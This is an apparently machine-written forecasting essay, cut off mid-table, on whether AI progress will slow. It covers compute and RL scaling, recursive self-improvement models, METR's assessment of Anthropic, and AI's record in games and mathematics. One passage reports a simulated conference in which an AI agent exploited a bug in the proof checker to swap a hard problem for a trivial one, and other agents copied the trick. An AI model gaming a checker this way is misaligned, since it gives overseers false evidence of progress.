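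Together the gains come to 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the threefold in Genewein and colleagues' breakdown, perhaps because many improvements help only in larger runs. Small models also benefit more from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity to spare, so the 12-fold figure may overstate the gain from data in the largest models. Patel and Han add that efficiency figures leave out much of the value of better designs, which made very large training runs possible.

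In 2019, a standard public collection held about nine billion tokens, or word fragments, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Later collections drew on the whole web, an expansion that can't be repeated, and used software to pick out the most useful text. Patel and Han say the main source of pretraining gains will stall if AI-generated text is a poor substitute, though they have no particular reason to expect that and did not test it. Genewein and colleagues warn that today's systems can degrade when they learn from AI-generated text, but think developers may overcome the data shortage by letting models learn from their own actions in simulations and the real world.

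### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL), which companies use to build reasoning models, already reduces the dependence on human text. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time measuring how performance rises with RL compute. For a fixed model and fixed training data, the results followed a sigmoid:

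R − R0 = (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on 1,000 maths problems kept out of training, and R0 is its starting value. A is the ceiling on R, C is the RL compute spent so far, and Cmid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets how steeply performance rises. If B is 2, close to the value for their best method, a run that has used three times Cmid has made 90% of its eventual gain.

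In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The curve forecast well because they held the model, data and method constant and already had half of the run to fit.

Changing any of these conditions moved the ceiling. With one early method, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Every curve in the study flattens, and some flattening was inevitable because the measure cannot exceed 1. But a company that keeps improving its methods and enlarging its models can move to curves with higher ceilings.

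A more serious objection is the amount of compute RL needs. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL can use compute as much as a million times less efficiently than pretraining. A model in pretraining gets feedback on every word it predicts, while in RL it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether the final answer was right.

Companies could ignore that inefficiency while RL was a small part of training. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A tenfold increase in RL from there raises total training compute by about a third. Another tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and Genewein and colleagues say that the later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

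In February 2026 this led to a prediction that time horizons, which had grown faster since 2024, would return to doubling every seven months by 2027. RL already took a large share of spending, so companies could no longer scale it up cheaply. Even then, two years of faster growth would have put AI about two years ahead of the older trend.

The slowdown has not appeared so far. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is about the same as before, though a trend fitted to many months of data could hide a slowdown in the last few. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold on the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Both may have got the same boost from large-scale RL at different times. If so, there is less reason to expect a further speedup. But each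 company's progress has stayed roughly steady at its new, faster rate, rather than slowing as it would if the boost were fading.

Another method may already be extending the gains. Reasoning models do better when they spend more compute on a problem, but early ones such as o1 probably stopped improving beyond the largest amount they had used in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, finds that some newer models keep improving well past that point. He thinks AI companies learned to do this only within the past year, and perhaps only in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can tell whether it is making progress. Users pay for the extra thinking every time, but companies can train later models on the solutions so that those models need less thinking to reach them.

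### The case that current methods fall short

More compute will not bring AI to human level if current methods cannot get there. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that today's combination of pretraining, fine-tuning and reasoning is insufficient. Models still need much larger working memories, the ability to keep learning after training, and better decision-making in changing environments. Genewein and colleagues treat these as extensions of current methods, and researchers are working on all of them. But a forecast that only extrapolates effective compute leaves out the time needed to invent them.

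Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) is more pessimistic. Ruthenis accepts that scaling laws will hold, but says they describe how well a model predicts text, and that this can keep improving while general intelligence barely improves. He expects RL to produce reliable tools for tasks with easily checked answers, but little else. He thinks language models are good at scattered tasks close to their training data but go off course on long projects that take them far from it. He therefore expects AGI to need a different approach, which somebody will probably find in the 2030s.

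Some of Ruthenis's evidence is now out of date. He wrote that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough, but Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI converted a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. He also doubted that longer reasoning would let AI solve mathematics, and said that if it did, his other predictions might fail too. AI has since constructed a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. These successes refute his view of how far RL could go in mathematics and programming. But computers can check answers in both fields, so the successes don't refute his doubts about other kinds of work.

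### Kaplan's figures on training compute

In December 2026, after OpenAI had released figures of its own, Anthropic published figures (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*) suggesting that recent progress depended less on ever-larger training runs than outsiders had assumed. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). That total includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms.

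Outsiders had expected much larger runs. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. In a note quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer than 10^26 operations but that future models would be much bigger.

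Kaplan also compares models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, a measure of error in predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and still scores below both reasoning models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. The tests used different settings, so small differences in score mean little, but 22 points is a large gap.

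This supports Ruthenis's point that better text prediction does not guarantee greater ability. It also counts against his conclusion, because RL produced large gains in measured ability with hardly any change in pretraining. Pretraining progress has since sped up again. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Gains in ability did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

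Kaplan's figures are consistent with a larger role for compute. They cover most of Anthropic's models for the year, but Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN that the strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations. The figure for a training run also excludes the compute used in the experiments that led to it. Anthropic discovered better algorithms while its spending on compute rose fourfold a year, so its progress is weak evidence of how quickly it would discover them on a fixed budget.

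Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish says much of the recent gain in AI ability came from better algorithms, but he still calls compute an important foundation for AI research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects AI systems to take over more of the work on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow.

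## Whether AI systems doing AI research would postpone the bend

AI systems at the leading companies already write code, run experiments and tune training methods for their successors. Better AI can therefore do more research, which produces better AI. If this feedback loop is strong enough, it could keep progress going after companies slow their chip buying. Researchers judge how strong it would have to be using a model that economists first developed for research in general.

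### The feedback model

Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress is one version of this model. A is again the multiplier from better algorithms, or software quality, but research effort E now includes the work of people and AI systems as well as the compute for experiments. The growth rate of A is then

(dA/dt)/A = E^λ · A^(−β)

As before, λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work.

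Suppose that better software raises research effort in proportion, so that E = A. The growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ/β is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays constant if it equals 1, which makes growth exponential.

The table assumes that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling of A takes six months. Its last column gives the time for ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement.

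| Feedback | Each doubling compared with the one before | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| None (effort stays fixed) | 41% longer | 37 years |
| λ/β = 0.5 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| λ/β = 0.8 | 7% longer | 7 years |
| λ/β = 1 | the same | 5 years |
| λ/β = 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years |
| λ/β = 1.5 | 16% shorter | 2.6 years |

Below the threshold, progress bends but has no ceiling. With λ/β at 0.5, A eventually grows roughly as the fourth power of time, so its percentage growth keeps falling, but A still passes any fixed level. Weak feedback cuts the wait for ten doublings to 12 years, from 37 years with no feedback.

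Above the threshold, the equation makes A infinite within a finite time, which is seven and a half years when λ/β is 1.2. Something would have to slow real growth before then, so even a self-sustaining acceleration would only postpone the bend.

### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could keep accelerating like this. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each generation of AI systems will have to do far more work for the same gain.

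The chip figures show that ideas get harder to find, but in this model they still favor the feedback loop from AI systems doing AI research. During steady growth, λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology level (A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (E). Chip density doubled about every two years for four decades, or about 20 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, so λ/β for chips is near 5. If the number of chip researchers had risen in proportion to chip density, progress in the model would have sped up enormously.

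The ratio is much less certain for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast algorithms improve, from 2.5-fold a year for frontier pretraining to tenfold for the whole process. It also reports that staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold. If research effort has been growing threefold a year, λ/β is between 0.8 and 2.1, so AI could be above or below the threshold.

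Thorstad's other argument is harder to answer. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, in chess for example. Research effort might then rise much more slowly than A, in which case a high λ/β would not be enough to postpone the bend.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by asking how much more productive research becomes with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On their figures, the loop sustains itself if each point adds at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports of their own speed that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and think the gain per point has been rising.

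At 9% against a threshold of 15%, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Each gain in software would produce a further gain 0.6 times as large, then another 0.36 times as large, and so on, adding up to 2.5 times the original gain. If companies kept adding people and chips at the old rate, software would eventually improve about two and a half times as fast as it would without AI's help. The loop can therefore produce a large speed-up even if it would fade without those added people and chips.

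### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of how fast the loop is running comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself.

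On METR's main measure, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Most of the METR team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

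The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations: the method may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed substantially in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

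Readers cannot check how METR reached the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), so it had a commercial interest in appearing to improve quickly. METR kept control of its own conclusions, which makes them more credible than a company announcement. But Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

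### A jump or a lasting change

Anthropic's scores rose sharply with its Mythos models, so a simpler explanation may be that Mythos brought a single jump and progress has since continued at the old pace from a higher level. Mowshowitz accepts that this explanation could fit the public models taken alone.

METR rejected the explanation that progress made a single jump and then returned to its old rate, because the newest unreleased models improved faster than that rate. Including these models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

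The increase may combine a jump with a lasting acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper trend afterwards, which fitted quite well. The later trend was 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as the earlier one, so the jump may account for part of the increase, but a good deal of lasting acceleration remains.

A lasting acceleration could still have a cause other than AI systems doing research, such as the boost from RL that nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic got later than OpenAI. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. The RL explanation fits the public figures about as well as METR's does. METR's reasons for preferring its own explanation are redacted, so which one outsiders accept depends largely on how much they trust METR.

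### From better AI to more research labour

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen all three, but by very different amounts.

His view has changed most on the first stage, where he now considers the effect much stronger. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model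 made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Cotra reaches a similar figure by working back from a doubling of overall progress. Ability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if growth in training compute has not sped up, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend on both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, and growth in compute for experiments has not sped up either, labour must rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because ideas have become harder to find during the months of faster progress.

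That calculation assumes both METR's doubling and that AI caused it, so it isn't independent evidence for either. On the same assumptions, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress again would take another fourfold increase in labour, plus whatever the shortage of easy ideas adds.

AI labour also costs money. dprkay reads OpenAI's published chart as showing that, by mid-August 2026, the tenth of its researchers who used AI most were each using at least $7,500 of it a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Over 250 working days, that comes to almost $2 million per researcher. Even if the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of the list price, as dprkay supposes, the company could afford only a few more doublings unless each unit of AI work became cheaper.

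### Whether experiments run short of compute

More labour does not help if researchers spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. Some economists expected this bottleneck to stop the loop almost immediately. At Anthropic, the pace of progress nearly doubled even though compute growth did not speed up. Davidson takes this as evidence against a strict bottleneck, provided that AI labour caused most of the speed-up. He still finds it plausible that compute will become the limit later, once labour has grown further relative to compute. Cunningham and colleagues say the one attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

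Researchers can get more out of limited compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems do this on eight research problems, including choosing training text and fine-tuning models. The system being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run had 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem was used as the standard. A system that matches the best human's 40-hour result in 20 hours has a compute multiplier of 2.

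Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since. They now double with every 4.6 points on the ECI, so steady gains on the index have brought exponential gains in research efficiency. This is the best available answer to Thorstad's worry about linear performance, at least for this skill.

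Having AI choose the experiments could also make progress self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues leave this choice out of their calculation. Jaffe and Sherburn include it and find that progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range, as long as AI directed all the experiments and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments used more than about 30% of spending.

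Some other results are less encouraging. The quality of the systems' final answers doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The two trends are compatible because scores flatten as a run goes on, so a slightly better answer can be worth many hours of computing. But a company trying to advance the frontier needs better answers as well as quicker ones. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, as happens in much real research, the multipliers of the two systems tested fell by about half. The systems were also worse than the experts at judging whether a small improvement was just noise.

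None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new idea. None of the human submissions did either, so this does not set AI apart from the experts. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the rare inventions that open up a new line of progress. It also does not test the ability to decide which problems are worth solving.

All eight problems also fitted on a single chip, so the benchmark cannot test whether AI would find methods that help mainly in very large training runs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgment too.

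Companies can also spend what they earn from AI on more chips, which creates a second, slower feedback loop. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. Companies with that much revenue can outbid other buyers for existing chips, but they cannot quickly relieve a shortage of computing power by producing more, because new chip factories take years to build.

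### From research effort to better AI

Davidson's smallest change is to the last stage, in which research effort turns into better AI. Part of the recent acceleration came from RL, which made the same amount of work produce more progress. Someone who attributes less of the acceleration to AI labour should attribute more of it to these higher returns. But if the boost from RL was a one-time gain, it is a poor guide to future returns.

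Even a loop above its threshold might speed up progress only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues imagine that AI improves some algorithms and not others. If two necessary processes each use half of a company's compute and AI can speed up only one, overall efficiency can never more than double, even if that process ends up needing almost no compute. Other gains have a limit too. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

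Spurts like these are more likely where results are quick to check, because AI helps most there. On a chart, a spurt would look like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration until the easy improvements ran out. A year of faster progress at one company isn't enough to tell the two apart.

### Before or after human level

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds that AI self-improvement can become self-amplifying at any level of ability, below or above that of humans, depending on how well each improvement carries over to the next generation and how quickly research gets harder. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking the chance that research would speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

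The loop can also delay the bend without reaching its threshold, because it only has to make up for slowdowns elsewhere. By Genewein and colleagues' figures for the past decade, if spending stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year instead of threefold to maintain the growth of effective compute. That is 1.8 times their old pace on a logarithmic scale, slightly less than the two- to threefold speed-up that Cotra infers for Anthropic today.

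If the present speed-up lasted and spread to other companies, it could roughly offset a halt in spending growth, with progress slowing from its current pace to about the average of the past decade. Sustaining that pace would take ever more AI labour, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while experimental compute grew only as fast as hardware improved. This might work for a few years, which would be about long enough if AI is already close to human level. If human level is several decades away at the old pace, a loop below the threshold will not be enough.

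If the loop starts only after AI reaches human level, it matters much less to whether progress levels off before or after that point. If it needs AI that can do everything a research team does, including choosing the problems, then AI will already match people in one of the most demanding professions before the loop starts to speed up research. The loop would then mostly determine how far AI goes beyond people.

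An important exception is that AI could master AI research before most other professions, since so much of it consists of writing code and running tests. The loop in which AI improves AI might then close while AI was still well behind people in management, law or teaching. This would help in those fields only if better algorithms also made AI better at that work. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an open question, because the loop needs only the narrow skill of finding better algorithms. Progress on that skill could accelerate for years while a shortage of suitable data held back the broader abilities that most jobs require.

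## Whether ability would level off near the human level

AI's abilities might level off close to people's for several reasons, including a shortage of suitable data. If any of these reasons holds, a small difference in where AI levels off could determine whether it ever reaches human level. If nothing ties AI's limit to human ability, the two would be close only by coincidence, and AI would probably either go far past people or stop well short of them.

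### Learning from people

Language models start by learning to predict human writing, which might limit them to about the ability of the people who wrote it. If the best human writing set the ceiling, AI could still reach human level, though perhaps only after its inflection point. Human level in this dispute means the level of competent professionals, and much of the published work in medicine or law comes from leading people in those fields. A ceiling below human level is more likely in work that people rarely write down, such as calming an angry client.

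Models can also become more accurate than the people they learn from. Suppose five doctors each read a scan correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right 94% of the time, so a model that learned to predict the majority's answer would be more accurate than any of the five. The gain disappears if the doctors all make the same mistakes, because the model would learn those too.

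Genewein and colleagues describe a deeper possible limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that a computer cannot discover basic new concepts by computation alone, because somebody with experience of the world has to connect symbols to physical reality. The group imagines a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science from before Isaac Newton. They think this model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity without calculus or electromagnetism to build on. If the barrier is real, AI can beat people only by applying human ideas faster and with more memory.

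That thought experiment sets a very high standard. No single person got from the science before Newton to relativity either. That took many people more than two centuries of work, including experiments. Most professionals never invent a basic concept, so an AI system that couldn't invent one might still match them. The abstraction barrier is a reason to expect limits on AI's scientific discoveries, but it gives little reason to expect AI to level off below the human level.

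### Where feedback runs out

Reinforcement learning does not need human examples, but it needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. If people do the grading, they can reward only the improvements they recognise. When two answers are both better than anything they could produce, they may prefer the more persuasive one to the more correct one.

Nobody knows how to build tests that measure general ability, that developers can produce quickly, and that still work once AI is better than the people writing them. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem. Without such tests, training may stall, or AI systems may learn to exploit errors in existing tests.

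Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some objected and tried to alert the organisers. The checker's results alone would have looked like a burst of progress.

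The Evaluation Problem is less serious while AI is below human level, because more skilled people can still grade its work. A senior lawyer can judge a junior's contract, and people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have done themselves. The difficulty at that stage is mainly that expert grading is slow and expensive. A company that trains AI to run year-long projects might get only one verdict per project per year. The lack of superhuman judges is therefore a reason to expect trouble around the level of the best experts, but not to expect AI to stop below the level of competent professionals.

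Genewein and colleagues suggest extending the feedback by having AI systems write tests for each other, for example by competing, or by rewarding progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery. Discoveries are rare, though, so training on them would be slow and noisy.

### Limits on brains that machines do not share

The limits on human brains seem to have little to do with any limit on intelligence itself. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, an adult brain runs on about 20 watts, and people have only a few decades in which to learn. A company can give a machine more chips and power, and keep training it for as long as that helps.

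Machines have other advantages that grow with computing power. Today's models can read several books in seconds. Developers can copy a trained system along with everything it has learned, and identical copies can pool what each of them learns. For these reasons Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems as well as single ones. (They define human level as the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks, a lower standard than a competent professional's.)

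However, more computing power has not been enough by itself. In *The shape of AGI* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak cites Cotra's estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many, yet Grok 4 did not match people at most work. If this very rough estimate is right, current methods achieve much less per operation than brains do. Machines lack biological limits, so they could go far beyond people, but today's methods may not get them there.

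The argument from copies has a similar gap. If each AI system stalled at human level while effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, companies could run a thousand times as many systems after three years. That would help a lot with work that divides into parts, such as checking a million lines of code, but less with a negotiation that none of the systems could handle. A large group can take AI well past human level once single systems are competent, but it makes up less reliably for a skill that all of them lack.

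### How AI crossed the human range in earlier tasks

If human ability were a natural barrier, AI progress should have slowed near the level of the best people in tasks AI has already mastered. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, recorded when AI went from beginner level to the level of top human performers in several tasks.

| Task | AI crossed the human range | Years taken | What happened next |
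|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957–2006 | 49 | Ratings kept rising at about the same rate |
| English draughts | about 1956–1994 | 38 | Perfect play by 2007 |
| Go | before 1987–2017 | more than 30 | A much stronger version within months |
| StarCraft | 1998–2018 | about 20 | Further progress to 2020 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012–2015 | 3 | Slower progress to 2020 |

Chess has the best measurements. Players have Elo ratings, and someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program had a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957 and reached 2902 in 2006, just above the highest rating any person has achieved. It gained an average of 43 points a year over that period. By 2020 the best program was at 3558, a gain of 47 points a year since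 2006. The figure for 1957 is uncertain, and programs and people get their ratings against different opponents, but chess programs show no sign of having slowed as they passed the best humans.

In Go, training without human examples did not keep DeepMind's program at human level. In May 2017 the program, AlphaGo, beat the world's top-ranked player. By October DeepMind had a version that had learned only by playing against itself, as Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, equivalent to a lead of about 360 Elo points.

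AI progress in draughts reached a ceiling set by the rules of the game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* treats progress as complete in 2007, when researchers worked out how either player can guarantee a draw from the start. The best human may already have been close to perfect in 1994, when the champion Marion Tinsley drew all six games against the program Chinook before illness forced him to withdraw. If people are already near the limit of a task, AI can match them but cannot go far beyond them.

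The StarCraft result needs more caution. AlphaStar won 5–0 against a strong professional who was 13th in that year's championship standings. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that this win does not make AlphaStar the better player in general, and that the comparison depends on how fast the program is allowed to give commands.

Image recognition scores look more like a plateau near human level. The best error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for the better of two trained people. Accuracy then rose more slowly, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Only 4.5 percentage points were left to gain, so improvement in the score had to slow whatever happened to the underlying ability.

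Programs that detect diabetic eye disease stayed close to human level for much longer. One from 1996 caught 88% of cases and correctly cleared 84% of healthy eyes, compared with 82% and 95% for the average specialist. Google's programs matched specialists overall in late 2016. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson says this took around ten years, though the dates are 20 years apart. The studies measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of several specialists, so a program could score higher than each specialist but never higher than the panel, even if it learned to see signs of disease that they all missed.

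These histories are strong evidence against a natural barrier at human ability. They are much weaker evidence about work that only people can grade, because the rules of every game on the list determine who won.

### Mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics is closer to professional work than chess is, and AI crossed the human range there much faster. The mathematician Daniel Litt points out in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers three years earlier. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By September 2026 they were solving major open questions by themselves, without having visibly paused at the level of professional mathematicians.

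An internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The solution includes a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The result could therefore be due to the number of agents rather than the ability of any one of them.

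That explanation does not fit the results that OpenAI released on 6 October. They covered 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. AI fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, far too little for thousands of agents. They very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so AI was not just looking for counterexamples to other people's conjectures.

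In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, while working with internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Even allowing for the human help, AI has clearly gone beyond the best humans at solving open problems, although OpenAI's model made no reported progress on 90% of the roughly 4,000 problems from which its October results came.

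The results also bear on whether AI can do more than repeat human ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer found a technique from his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as different as they could be. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative". Litt is more reserved about some earlier results, noting in *The End of Mathematics* (2026) that they completed solutions after deep recent work by others. Both observations fit a system that builds on human concepts. But combining those concepts in new ways was enough to solve problems that the people who invented the concepts had failed to solve, so learning from human writing does not by itself limit AI to human level.

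Mathematics has unusually good feedback, which limits how far this lesson applies. Some of the Evaluation Problem remains even there, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. Litt expects AI to learn to make this check too. In fields without anything like Lean, a company would first have to find a way to tell a superhuman answer from a merely convincing one.

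### A separate curve for each kind of task

Being superhuman at proofs does not make AI superhuman at everything a mathematician does. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI raises productivity by around 50%, even though AI can often do hours of work in minutes. If AI did its part instantly, a 50% gain would mean that this part had taken only a third of the time, and that the rest went to steps where AI gives little help. Mathematicians also think of theorems worth proving and reorganise arguments to make them clearer, and AI is still bad at some of these steps.

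Barak argued in 2023 that no single number measures general intelligence, or even the intelligence needed for one job. At the time, GPT-4 could score above the median on 20 advanced school exams yet fail to notice that it had lost a game of noughts and crosses. Barak drew five skills as sigmoid curves against computing power. Each skill appeared fairly suddenly, but at a different point, so their average rose much more gradually than any one of them.

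On this account, AI reaches human level on "most intellectual tasks" when more than half of the curves have passed the human mark. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can differ from average ability reaching human level. In the example, ability at each of five types of task follows a logistic curve with a growth rate k of 1 per year, on a scale where human level is 1. Coding has a ceiling of 4 and an inflection point in year 3; mathematics, a ceiling of 4 and year 5; data analysis, 2 and year 8; management, 0.8 and year 6; and negotiation, 0.5 and year 9.

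| Year | Coding | Mathematics | Data analysis | Management | Negotiation | Average | Types at human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 1 of 5 |
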